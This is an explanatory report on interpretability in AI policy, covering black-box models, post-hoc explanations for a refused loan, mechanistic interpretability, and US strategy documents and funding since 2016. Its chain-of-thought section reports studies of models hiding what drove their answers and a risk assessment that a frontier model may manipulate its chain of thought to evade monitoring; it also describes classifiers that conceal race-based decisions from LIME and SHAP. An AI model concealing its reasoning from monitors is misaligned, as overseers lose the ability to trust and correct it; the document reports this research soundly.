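# Claims about interpretability in AI policy: strategies, testimony, funding and law

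## What does it mean to call an AI system a black box, and what does interpretability offer?

An AI system is called a black box when people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot tell from its workings why it produced a particular output. Interpretability is people's ability to understand how a model produces its outputs, and also the research that seeks this ability. Both terms appear in national strategies, research budgets, parliamentary evidence and statutes, on matters ranging from refused loans to the safety of the most powerful language models.

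Explainability, a related term, is the ability to give a person an understandable account of a system's output or decision, whether or not the account reflects the internals. A bank can give a rejected applicant a clear explanation that has little to do with the calculation behind the decision. Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that builds methods for explaining machine-learning outputs to users. It took its name from a 2016 programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, a review of EU, US and UK documents, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) found no agreed definition of either explainability or interpretability, even among people who write AI standards, and policy texts often conflate the two.

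### Why a network is opaque when every number is visible

A model can be a black box because its owner keeps it secret or because it is too complicated for any human to follow, a distinction Rudin (2018) draws in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, is secret, but Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, people could understand it if the company published it. Most neural networks would be too complicated to follow even if their owners published them.

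A neural network turns its input into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values, called parameters, then adds up the results and applies a simple function. Gemma-3-12B, a Google language model, has 48 layers and about 12 billion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download its trained parameters. Someone with the file can look up any parameter and, given enough time, recalculate any output by hand. But the file doesn't include a description that a person could use, such as labels marking parameters as "income" or "caution".

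A training process, rather than a programmer, sets those numbers. It adjusts all the parameters little by little until the outputs fit the examples. Developers design this process, but in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms that result, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025). Early researchers hoped that each part of a network would have one job, but they found that single neurons respond to several kinds of thing, as do attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. A network may also solve a problem differently from a person. A small one that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a Fourier transform, a technique from signal processing, and researchers worked this out only afterwards. Sharkey and colleagues therefore set a demanding test for understanding.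 Knowledge of the mechanisms must let people predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve some other practical goal such as controlling it.

### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's system refuses a loan to a woman with a credit score of 580, an annual income of $28,000 and $10,000 of existing debt. The figures come from a worked example in *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025). She might receive a reason code, a short standard phrase such as "credit score too low". *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) notes that US credit statutes set requirements for notices that give reasons for certain credit decisions. The bank's analysts might look at a ranking of the inputs that mattered, and researchers with access to the model might search for a feature inside it. If a language model made the decision, it might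 also give a written rationale. Any of these explanations can misdescribe how the system reached its decision, except a reason code that comes straight from a model people can read.

### Models simple enough to read

Such models exist, and some are very small. A scoring system that Rudin reproduces predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. It adds points for past arrests and for being between 18 and 24, subtracts one for being 40 or over, and converts the total, from −1 to 4, into a risk between 11.9% and 95.3%. The entire model fits in five lines. A lending scorecard would work the same way, and a refused applicant's reason code would be the line that lowered her score most. She could also check the scoring for mistakes. COMPAS, by contrast, takes more than 130 entries, and Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all surveys will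 contain an error.

A computer can find these models by search. The program looks for the model that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model),

where λ is the price of complexity. With λ at 0.01, an extra rule must cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. One such search produced a list of three rules, using age, sex and past offences, that Rudin reports to be as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

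The main weakness of interpretable models is that they are hard to produce and don't suit every task. Finding a simple, accurate model is computationally hard in the worst case and needs people who know the domain, and a vendor will struggle to charge for a model made of three rules. Rudin denies that readability must reduce accuracy when the data form a table of meaningful columns, as loan data do. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025), which used about 396,000 loan records from the lending platform LendingClub, offers some support for this. LightGBM, a conventional program that combines many decision trees, scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three language models, with no training on the loan data, scored between 0.61 and 0.67. But the paper treats LightGBM as the interpretable baseline, while Rudin classes boosted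 trees of this sort as complex, so the comparison doesn't show how a true scorecard would have done. No scorecard can do the work of a general-purpose language model. Research on networks that are interpretable by design continues, but much of the early work, as Sharkey and colleagues describe it, used small or medium-sized models.

### Explanations after the fact

A post-hoc explanation is an account of an output made after the fact by a separate method. The best-known methods, LIME and SHAP, never open the model. Starting from the refused application, the software makes many altered copies, with less debt in one and a different income in another, runs each through the bank's system and records how the output moves. It then fits a simple linear formula that imitates the system in the neighbourhood of this one applicant. As Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*,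 set it out, the formula g is the one that minimises

Σ [f(x′) − g(x′)]² π(x′) + Ω(g).

Here f is the bank's system, x′ stands for each altered copy, π gives more weight to copies close to the real application, and Ω penalises complicated formulas. LIME sets π and Ω by rules of thumb, while SHAP derives them from game theory.

For the woman in the example, the SHAP values are −0.35 for her credit score, −0.25 for her income, −0.15 for her debt and +0.10 for her length of employment, which counted in her favour. An analyst can use these values, but the applicant needs them explained, and in the worked case a language model does this in plain sentences. It ends by noting that a higher income would probably make the income figure less negative, which gives her little practical guidance. A counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision,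 would serve her better. In Rudin's example, a borrower would have qualified with $1,000 less debt, though what counts as the smallest change differs from one borrower to the next.

The formula only imitates the original model. Rudin argues that if it matched the original everywhere, the bank could use the formula instead. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about a tenth of the cases, and even one that always agrees may use different inputs. For instance, where race correlates with age and criminal history, an imitation could attribute a prediction to race although the original never uses race. The opposite can also happen. On three datasets, one of them German loan records, Slack and colleagues showed that a classifier can decide on race or gender alone while LIME and SHAP leave that attribute out of the important factors. A reason code that the bank takes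 from a SHAP ranking is open to all these errors. Rudin would call the output a summary of predictions instead of an explanation, which seems fair. It does at least come from running the real system, and the method works on any kind of model, though it took about 440 runs per applicant in the LendingClub study.

### Looking inside the network

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to identify the internal features and computations that cause a neural network's behaviour. Some researchers start from a concept and look for it, usually with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect whether certain information is present in the activations (the numbers flowing through the layers for a given input). Others take the network apart and study what each piece does. One tool for this is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few entries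 from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry, or feature, will match something a person can name. A circuit is a group of components that together carry out one step of a task. All three are meant for developers and researchers.

*Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) illustrates what this could add to the loan case. It is a preliminary draft by two Bank of England staff members and gives their views, not the Bank's. They tested Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair differed only in the name, one associated with Black people and the other with White people. The model approved 27.13% of the first group and 27.27% of the second, so an audit of its decisions would have found no sign of bias. Inside the network, however, the average difference between the two groups grew layer by layer and shrank to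 almost nothing only at the end.

To learn whether this difference could affect a decision, Tripathy and Buckmann multiplied it and added it to the activations of approved applicants with White-associated names. In the middle layers, at the greatest strength, nearly every approval became a refusal. Adding differences between names from the same group had much less effect. Pushing applicants with Black-associated names in the opposite direction also did little, though in a second model, Qwen2.5, this asymmetry was reversed. The greatest strength was 40 times the difference the names themselves produce, so the experiment shows what the signal can do when amplified. The near-equal approval rates suggest that it does not decide ordinary applications. Tripathy and Buckmann then searched four layers with ready-made sparse autoencoders and found no feature that represented race. They suggest that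 either the information is spread over many features or the dictionary of some 16,000 entries was too small.

Examining the network's internals might therefore show that it holds information associated with the refused applicant's race. A SHAP ranking would not reveal this if the form has no box for race. It could at most list an input that acts as a stand-in, such as the university a borrower attended, which *Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) found to be a strong signal for race inside the model Mistral v0.3. But the network may hold the information without using it, so the finding would not establish that race decided the case. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's open problems that probes detect correlations rather than causes, and that the methods for taking networks apart lack a solid theory.

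Interpretability also has practical limits. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) criticise much of the research for using small models and simplified tasks, often predicting a single next word. Most methods need direct access to a model's parameters, but safety concerns centre on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release), whose parameters companies often keep private. In one benchmark the paper cites, the simpler methods of prompting a model or training it further often steered its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Orgad and colleagues still defend the field, arguing that ordinary tests detect a failure without showing where it comes from.

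### The written chain of thought

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Anyone can read this text, called the chain of thought, without special tools or access to the model's parameters. For the refused applicant, it might read, "Her income is low for the sum requested, a credit score of 580 suggests past arrears, and the risk is too high." The chain of thought is an output like any other, and the network may have reached its decision by another route, even if the text resembles a loan officer's memo.

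In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) used probes to infer what three open-weight models were computing and checked whether the models' written steps matched. Agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.76 across three kinds of task, where 1 is full agreement. In one task, they added a misleading hint to a question, such as a remark that a reliable expert favours a certain answer. When the hint drove the answer, two of the models acknowledged it only 23% to 29% of the time. In multiplication, one model wrote out consistent partial products but produced the final figure by recall in almost a quarter of cases. The models were small, with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The probes were right only 83% to 91% of the time on new cases, so some of the mismatch may be probe error.

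Closer to the bank's situation, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) describes a hiring test in which a model's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and female candidates. For 63 résumés, changing only the demographic signal flipped the decision, but neither keyword searches nor a frontier model's reading of the justifications found any mention of race or gender. In the LendingClub study, AlMarri and colleagues found that Gemma-2-9B described a high debt-to-income ratio as counting against repayment, while its SHAP values pointed the other way at high ratios. In a companion study, *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues asked four models which way each factor pushes on three financial tasks, including loan repayment. When the prompt also asked for reasons, the answers agreed with SHAP for 29% to 57% of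 factors on average, where guessing would give 33%. SHAP is an approximation, and the models were describing factors in general, so the result does not show that any particular rationale is wrong, but it does mean that a bank cannot accept one without checking it.

It is uncertain how far this carries over to harder problems. The hiring paper acknowledges that the text may follow the computation more closely when a model needs the steps to reach an answer. Hong and colleagues raised their score by about a quarter on average by rewarding agreement with the probes during training. In some tasks the training changed only what the model reported, while in multiplication it changed how the model calculated. They also cite Anthropic's risk assessment of its frontier model Claude Mythos Preview, which concluded that the model may be better than the earlier Opus 4.6 at manipulating its chain of thought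 to evade monitoring on covert side tasks. For credit decisions, *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) warns against treating the appearance of deliberation as an assurance of fairness.

### Kinds of policy text and their force

Claims about interpretability methods appear in public documents that differ greatly in authority. Nannini and colleagues sort government texts into communications, reports, legally binding regulations and technical standards. Funding calls and testimony also belong on this list.

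A strategy sets out a government's aims, and a guideline recommends good practice. Both are non-binding and create no legal duty for companies, although agencies may plan their budgets around a strategy and a public buyer may write a guideline into its contracts. Standards are also usually voluntary until a law or contract refers to them. A funding call invites researchers to propose work that a government wants to pay for. Applying is voluntary, but the winners take on obligations. The funding is better evidence of a government's priorities than a paragraph in a strategy, but it doesn't show that the work succeeded.

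A bill becomes legally binding only when a legislature passes it. The EU's AI Act is binding law, and it attaches extra duties to high-risk systems, meaning those used in listed sensitive areas such as credit, hiring or policing. A system that judged the creditworthiness of individual borrowers would be high-risk. The articles of an EU law impose its duties, while the recitals that open it guide interpretation.

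Testimony is what a witness tells a legislative committee, in person or in writing. It has no legal force, and legislators may adopt it, ignore it or quote it years later in support of something else. Its influence is therefore hard to measure, as is the influence of a claim in a strategy or in the preamble to a law. A decision depended on a claim if it would probably have been different without that claim. If a ministry would have funded the same laboratory anyway, its decision did not depend on the black-box problem, even if its strategy mentions black boxes often.

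## How have US federal strategy documents described interpretability since 2016?

Every US administration since 2016 has published a strategy acknowledging that people often cannot tell why an AI system produced its output, and has asked for research on the problem. Until 2023, these strategies focused mostly on doctors, operators and people affected by a decision, and cited trust, bias and rights as reasons for the research. In July 2025, the White House focused on the inner workings of frontier models and gave national security as the main reason. Few of these documents bind companies, so their direct effect has been on how federal agencies fund research and use AI.

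### Explanations for users, 2016

In October 2016, the Obama administration published the first national plan for AI research, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*. In it, the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across agencies for the White House, set out seven strategies for federally funded research. The government had invested about $1.1 billion in unclassified AI research in 2015. The council wanted federal funding to concentrate on areas that companies would probably neglect.

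The council discussed explainability under its strategy on safety and security. It called increasing the "explainability" or "transparency" of AI a key research challenge, using the two words interchangeably. It said that many algorithms, including those based on deep learning, were opaque to users, and that there were few ways of explaining their results. It gave the example of healthcare, where doctors need explanations to justify a diagnosis or a course of treatment. It therefore asked researchers to develop systems "intrinsically capable of explaining the reasons for their results to users".

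A strict reading of this rules out most post-hoc explanations, because SHAP and similar methods work from outside the system. The council also wrote that techniques with built-in explanations, such as decision trees (which sort cases through a series of simple questions), are generally less accurate. It cited no evidence for this, and two years later Rudin disputed it for data in tables with meaningful columns. If she is right, hospitals could have used simpler models to get some of what the council wanted, without waiting for a research breakthrough.

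The council gave a separate reason for interpretability under the strategy on ethics and law, where it asked for systems whose decisions are "easily interpretable by humans" so that people can examine them for bias. In a passage on trust, it added that people tend to trust complex systems whose operation they can see and whose results they can check, though elsewhere in the plan it warned of both undertrust and overtrust.

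All of this concerned people who use AI systems or are affected by their results. The plan's two closing recommendations, for a framework to coordinate AI research and a study of the research workforce, did not mention explainability.

### Public trust under the first Trump administration

President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, in February 2019. The order directed agencies to prioritise AI research in their budgets. It also stated that the United States must foster public trust in AI and protect civil liberties and privacy if Americans are to benefit fully from the technology.

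The National Science and Technology Council revised its research plan in June 2019. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) repeats word for word the 2016 passages on explainability for doctors and on examining decisions for bias. Nearly 50 organisations and individuals had answered a request for comments. Many endorsed the earlier plan, and none asked the council to remove a strategy. Michael Kratsios, then a White House technology adviser, signed the covering letter. He later became director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which links the 2019 plan to the documents of 2025 and 2026.

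*Trump administration updates AI strategy, with emphasis on transparency, data integrity* (Miliard, *Healthcare IT News*) reported that the White House had set new objectives and wanted explainable healthcare systems instead of black boxes. Readers could easily have missed that the explainability aim was already almost three years old.

The council added a warning that as AI systems become more complex, it may become harder to explain their decisions well enough to justify high levels of trust. It also called for research on building ethical, legal and social concerns into AI through mechanisms such as explainability. But it stated that the plan made no recommendations on regulation and did not define research agendas for individual agencies. The plan described what the government expected of its research portfolio as a whole and left agencies to choose their projects.

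Executive Order 13859 required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules, to give agencies guidance on regulating AI outside government. OMB issued it in November 2020 as memorandum M-21-06, and one of its ten principles was disclosure and transparency. The appropriate amount of disclosure would depend on the context, including the possible harms and the technical state of the art. OMB also told agencies to avoid measures that needlessly hamper innovation, so they could consider transparency but had no instruction to demand it.

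In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, which set a firmer standard for the federal government's own use of AI. It listed nine principles of trustworthy AI for agencies outside the national security field and required agencies to compile inventories of how they used AI. Under the "Understandable" principle, agencies must ensure that subject-matter experts, users and others, as appropriate, can sufficiently understand the operations and outcomes of their AI applications. "Sufficiently" and "as appropriate" give agencies a lot of discretion, but the principle is one of the few provisions in the series that directs anyone to do more than research or planning.

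### Congress, a security commission and NIST's definitions

Congress addressed interpretability in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which began as a separate bill, H.R. 6216 (House Science Committee, 2026), and passed as part of the annual defence authorisation law for 2021. In the act, Congress directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency, to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. The framework had to include common definitions of several aspects of trustworthiness, with explainability and interpretability listed separately. Congress did not define either term, so NIST had to define them.

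The national security argument also entered official advice in March 2021, in the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018 to study AI in defence and intelligence. In a chapter on what they called justified confidence in AI systems, the commissioners reasoned that commanders would not adopt, and operators would not use, systems that behave unpredictably. They recommended more federal research on security and robustness, and work on interpretability and explainability so that users could better judge whether a system was operating as intended. The White House gave a similar reason in 2025. The commission could only advise, however, and the national research plan kept its emphasis on trust and social effects for another four years.

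NIST published two papers on the vocabulary in 2021. Their numbers are easy to swap. NISTIR 8367, by David Broniatowski, is *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. NISTIR 8312, by Jonathon Phillips and colleagues, is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Under the four principles, a system should:

- give evidence or reasons for its outputs;
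- do so in a form its intended users can understand;
- give explanations that correctly reflect how it reached the output;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in the output.

The third principle, which NIST calls explanation accuracy, is the hardest for common methods to meet. A bank that relies on a SHAP ranking can give a refused loan applicant a clear reason, which satisfies the second principle, but cite the wrong factor. NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so a bank could make a sound decision and still fail the third principle by explaining it wrongly.

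Broniatowski's paper distinguished an explanation, which describes the mechanism that led to an output, from an interpretation, which gives the output meaning for a particular person. NIST kept a similar distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, where explainability refers to a representation of the mechanisms underlying an AI system's operation, and interpretability refers to the meaning of its output in the context of its purpose. For the refused applicant, explainability would cover how the system turned her income and debts into a score, and interpretability would cover what the score means and why it led to a refusal.

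NIST's usage is almost the reverse of that in mechanistic interpretability, much of which NIST would place under explainability. In federal documents, "interpretability" therefore sometimes refers to communication with users and sometimes to the inner workings of neural networks.

The NIST framework lists "explainable and interpretable" among seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, privacy and the management of harmful bias. It is voluntary, and NIST accepts that an organisation may have to trade one characteristic against another. A company can follow the framework and still use a model it cannot interpret if it judges the risk acceptable.

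### Rights and foundation models under Biden

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which OSTP published in October 2022, made the strongest statement about people affected by decisions. Under "Notice and Explanation", one of its five protections, people should know when an automated system is in use and understand how and why it contributed to an outcome that affects them. Explanations should be technically valid, useful to the person who receives them, and proportionate to the risk. Requiring technical validity would exclude plausible explanations unrelated to the decision. The *Blueprint* was non-binding, so a refused applicant could not sue under it.

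The National Science and Technology Council also published the third research plan, *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), in May 2023. More than 60 people and organisations had sent comments, and most raised ethical and social implications or safety and security. The council referred readers to the *Blueprint* and the NIST framework for questions of regulation. It also rewrote the material on explainability and removed the 2016 passage about doctors, along with its subheading.

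The council now described interpretability as ensuring that users can make sense of a system's behaviour in context, much as NIST had done. It called the technical side explainability and treated it as only part of the challenge. The designer of an explanation also has to know what the recipient needs and how best to communicate it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well others understand them, and the council concluded that interpretability would require fundamental research into communications. This description has little in common with research on circuits in neural networks, which is also called interpretability.

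Other parts of the same plan dealt more directly with how networks work internally. The council wrote that scientists needed theoretical work to understand how generative AI functions. It asked for techniques to explain and interpret the outputs of foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many uses), and gave GPT-4 as an example. It also suggested that a better understanding of how deep networks build representations could lead to new designs that need less data. This proposal resembles mechanistic interpretability, though its stated purpose was better engineering.

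In 2016 the council asked researchers to make systems explain themselves. By 2023 it accepted that some systems would be deployed without a full explanation, and in its safety strategy it asked how much testing they would need first. This may be the most consequential change in the plan, because testing and interpretability are alternative ways of gaining confidence in a model. Tests show how a model behaves in the cases tried, while understanding its mechanism might show how it would behave in others, but researchers do not yet have that understanding for large models.

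President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Its best-known provisions required developers of powerful general-purpose models to report to the government on training and on the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately look for harmful behaviour. These rules generally applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and they did not require developers to explain how a model worked inside. The order also asked NIST to write a companion to its risk framework covering generative AI.

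Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI listed interpretability among several kinds of research that agencies might pursue on the safety and trustworthiness of AI, along with privacy technology and risks to civil liberties. The idea that national security agencies should care about interpretability was therefore not new in 2025.

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, in January 2025. His administration later wrote that the order had foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime". The revocation ended the reporting rules but had little effect on interpretability policy, since the order had not required interpretability. The *Blueprint* had never been binding, and companies could still use the NIST framework voluntarily.

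### Frontier models in the 2025 Action Plan

In July 2025, the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Under the heading "Invest in AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs", the White House states that the inner workings of frontier AI systems "are poorly understood". It adds that technologists know at a high level how large language models work but often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output.

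According to the passage, a model's behaviour can be hard to predict if nobody can explain its outputs, and this can make it challenging to use in defence, national security and other applications where lives are at stake. Breakthroughs would therefore help the United States use AI to its fullest potential in high-stakes national security work. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gave the same reason in its summary of the plan.

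The weakest step in the argument is the one from explanation to prediction. People can predict many things without knowing how they work, and a model that has passed thousands of relevant tests may be predictable enough for a particular job. The passage allows for this, since it states only that a lack of explanation "can" make prediction hard. The next part of the plan recommends investing in evaluations as another way to measure reliability. Testing works less well when conditions change or an adversary tries to provoke a failure, as is common in war. The argument for studying a model's internals is therefore stronger for military use than for many civilian uses, but it depends on researchers being able to use what they learn to predict the model's behavior.

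The White House recommended three actions:

- DARPA should launch a technology development programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack. Its partners would be the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's unit for testing AI models.
- The next national AI research plan should make fundamental advances in these subjects a priority.
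- Several departments and academic partners should coordinate a hackathon, in which researchers from US universities would test AI systems for transparency, effectiveness, control and security weaknesses.

All three are tasks for government and researchers. The plan sets a condition for developers of large language models who sell to the government, but that condition concerns objectivity and freedom from ideological bias. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, had argued that the government should favour interpretable AI when buying systems for high-stakes uses, but the plan's interpretability passage does not include that idea.

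The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its risk framework. The list did not include explainability or interpretability. The council had once justified interpretability as a means of finding bias, but it remained with a different justification.

### The research plan that has not appeared

The administration began work on a successor to the 2023 research plan before it published the Action Plan. On 29 April 2025 it asked the public how to rewrite the plan to secure the United States' position as the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan was to cover federal research over the next three to five years. The request came through NITRD, the office that coordinates federal computing research, whose *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) appeared that June. CNAS (2025), a think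 tank specialising in defence, advised the administration to fund high-risk research on interpretability and explainability, among other subjects, and linked this research to military operations.

No successor to the 2023 document had appeared by early October 2026. The National AI Initiative Act calls for the agencies to produce a strategic plan and update it at least every three years, so if the 2023 document was that plan, the next was due in May 2026. When the Action Plan came out, the American Institute of Physics noted that it named fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness as a priority for the future research plan. One of the White House's three recommendations therefore depends on a plan that has not been published.

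The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviews the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026, but its written assessment discusses neither interpretability nor the research plan. The administration had produced a completed public output for seven recommendations and partly carried out 54. Work continued on nine more, and the Wilson Center could not verify the other 33 from public evidence. It found that agencies had the strongest record on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document. Publishing a research plan is such a task, which makes the delay harder to explain.

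In September 2025 the White House (2025) sent agencies its research priorities for the 2027 budget, which included the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems among the areas of emphasis for fundamental AI research. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that Kratsios and the OMB director, Russell Vought, had sent the memorandum to agency heads. Because OMB reviews agencies' budget requests, such a memorandum has more influence over spending than most strategies do. But interpretability shares the list with new AI architectures, data-efficient techniques and security, and the passage sets no funding amount for any of them. The stated reason for emphasizing all of these areas is continued American leadership.

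The other document is the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August 2026 to satisfy a requirement in the CHIPS and Science Act. Its appendix updates the government's list of critical and emerging technologies. According to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* (2026), "interpretability and control" is one of 12 subfields under artificial intelligence and autonomy, alongside foundation models, swarms and autonomous command and control. The White House tells agencies to include a dedicated focus on the listed technology areas in their research. That instruction covers AI as a whole, and the subfields only illustrate each area's scope, so an agency could comply without studying interpretability.

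MeriTalk's *White House Strategy Sets National Security Tech Priorities for Federal R&D* reported that OSTP and the National Security Council will coordinate more detailed plans for individual technologies. An AI plan of that kind would be separate from the overdue research plan and narrower in purpose. If the government publishes only the security plan, it will have described interpretability as a national security matter but will have no current plan for civilian research on it.

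### The documents side by side

The table separates the systems people use to make decisions from the internals of general-purpose models. "Action" means what the authors told or advised someone to do about interpretability or a related idea.

| Document | Word used | Deployed decisions or model internals | Reason offered | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 research plan | Explainability, transparency, interpretable | Decisions and results that users see | Doctors' needs, trust, finding bias | Research priority |
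| Executive Order 13859 (2019) and OMB memorandum M-21-06 (2020) | Public trust; disclosure and transparency | Deployed applications | Public confidence, civil liberties, adoption | Agencies consider transparency when they regulate |
| 2019 research plan | As in 2016 | As in 2016 | As in 2016, with more on trustworthiness | Research priority |
| Executive Order 13960 (2020) | Understandable | Agencies' own applications | Public trust in government use of AI | Agencies ensure sufficient understanding |
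| National AI Initiative Act (in force 2021) | Explainability, interpretability | AI systems in general | Trustworthy AI | NIST writes definitions and a voluntary framework |
| National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Interpretability, explainability | Defence and intelligence systems in use | Justified confidence among users | Recommends research |
| NISTIR 8367 and 8312 (2021) | Explainability, interpretability | Mainly explanations to people | Trust, usable explanations | None; principles and analysis |
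| *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022) | Explanation | Decisions that affect individuals | Civil rights | Non-binding principle |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Explainability for mechanisms, interpretability for meaning | Both | Managing risk, trustworthiness | Voluntary practices |
| 2023 research plan | Explainability; interpretability as sense-making by users | Mainly decisions, with some work on foundation models | Accountability, trust, safe use | Research priority |
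| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | No central use of either word | Behaviour of powerful models in tests | Safety and security | Reports on training and testing |
| Action Plan (2025) | Interpretability | Internals of frontier models | Predictability in national security uses | DARPA programme, research plan, hackathon |
| 2027 budget memorandum (2025) | Interpretability | AI systems in general | American leadership | Agencies emphasise it in research |
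| National security technology strategy (2026) | Interpretability and control | AI and autonomy | National security | Agencies focus research on the wider AI area |

### Why the reasons changed

Part of the explanation is technical. In 2016 the council was thinking of systems that classify images or recommend a treatment, and a doctor could reasonably ask such a system for its reasons. By 2025 the leading systems were general-purpose language models that could write out reasons on request, but those reasons could be wrong, so the open question had become what happens inside the model. This change began before the second Trump administration. The 2023 plan, issued under a president who had made civil rights central to his AI policy, already called for theoretical work on generative AI and for methods of interpreting foundation models.

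The change of administration seems a better explanation than technology for why affected individuals disappeared from the passage. A bank can use a language model to judge loan applications, and the applicants have as much interest in an explanation as they had in 2016. But the White House had rejected Biden's approach to AI regulation and wanted equity language out of the NIST framework, so it was unlikely to present interpretability as a tool for finding discrimination. National security was a reason to support interpretability that suited its own priorities, and the 2021 commission had already worked out much of the argument.

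The change is narrower than a comparison of the *Blueprint* with the Action Plan suggests. Trump's 2019 and 2020 orders already used the language of civil liberties and public trust. OMB's April 2025 guidance on agencies' use of AI was titled *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, and it still required agencies to give people affected by high-impact systems a way to appeal. The Action Plan also lists distrust and poor understanding of AI as causes of slow adoption in healthcare, where the 2016 plan had begun. Rules on the government's own use of AI therefore still reflect concern for the people affected by decisions, while the passages about interpretability are now mostly about capability and control.

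Research done for the new reason could still serve the old purpose. A method that reveals hidden computations might help an army predict how a targeting system will behave, and might also help a regulator detect bias that tests of outcomes miss. Tripathy and Buckmann's experiment with mortgage applications suggests this is possible. But the reason for funding affects what researchers are asked to study. A programme for military reliability has little reason to run its tools on loan decisions, and people who want that work done can no longer cite a current research plan that calls for it.

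It is also unclear how much the national security reason for interpretability constrains the government. The White House wrote in 2025 that poor predictability makes advanced AI challenging to use where lives are at stake. The Wilson Center reports that a later presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, directed agencies to accelerate their access to advanced models. The administration evidently did not see the lack of interpretability as a reason to wait. The Action Plan likewise presented interpretability as a way to get more from AI, not as a condition for using it.

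Across the four administrations, the main response to opacity has been research. Apart from the principle in Executive Order 13960 for agencies' own systems, the documents do not make understanding a condition of deployment. The research plans and the Action Plan also do not define how much understanding would be enough. The council set no measure of explainability in 2016, and the White House set none for interpretability in 2025, although an obvious one follows from its own argument. If the purpose is to predict what a model will do, researchers could predict its behavior in unfamiliar conditions, then check whether knowledge of its internals made those predictions more accurate than ordinary testing did.

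## What has the US government paid for under the name of interpretability?

DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) have run the best-known federal programmes on explainability and interpretability. DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme paid mostly for explanations that users could read. NSF later paid for a facility that lets researchers examine the internals of large models. AI Forge, a joint programme that opened in 2026, covers both kinds of work and some other work. In late November 2026 its public site still listed no awards.

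The published sums include money that has been announced, appropriated or awarded. An agency announces money when it says what it intends to spend. Congress appropriates money when it passes a law allowing an agency to spend it, usually for accounts much broader than one research programme. An agency awards money when it signs a grant or contract. Announced sums can shrink or arrive late, so an award is the best evidence that research will take place.

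### Explainable AI, 2016 to 2021

DARPA called for XAI proposals in August 2016, two months before the Obama administration published the first national research plan. The research ran from May 2017 to 2021. The agency wanted explainable models that were still accurate, and it wanted users to understand these systems, manage them, and trust them to the right degree, which includes distrusting them when they are likely to be wrong.

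*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes how the agency organised the work. Gunning was the programme's first manager. Eleven teams, led by universities and companies such as Raytheon BBN, built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory handled evaluation. The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In one, an analyst sifts images and video and must decide which of the system's recommendations to follow up. In the other, an operator sends out an autonomous vehicle and later has to work out why it behaved as it did.

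Some teams altered neural networks so that their internal features would match things a person could name, and some used models with a readable structure from the start. Others treated the trained model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its outputs, much as LIME does.

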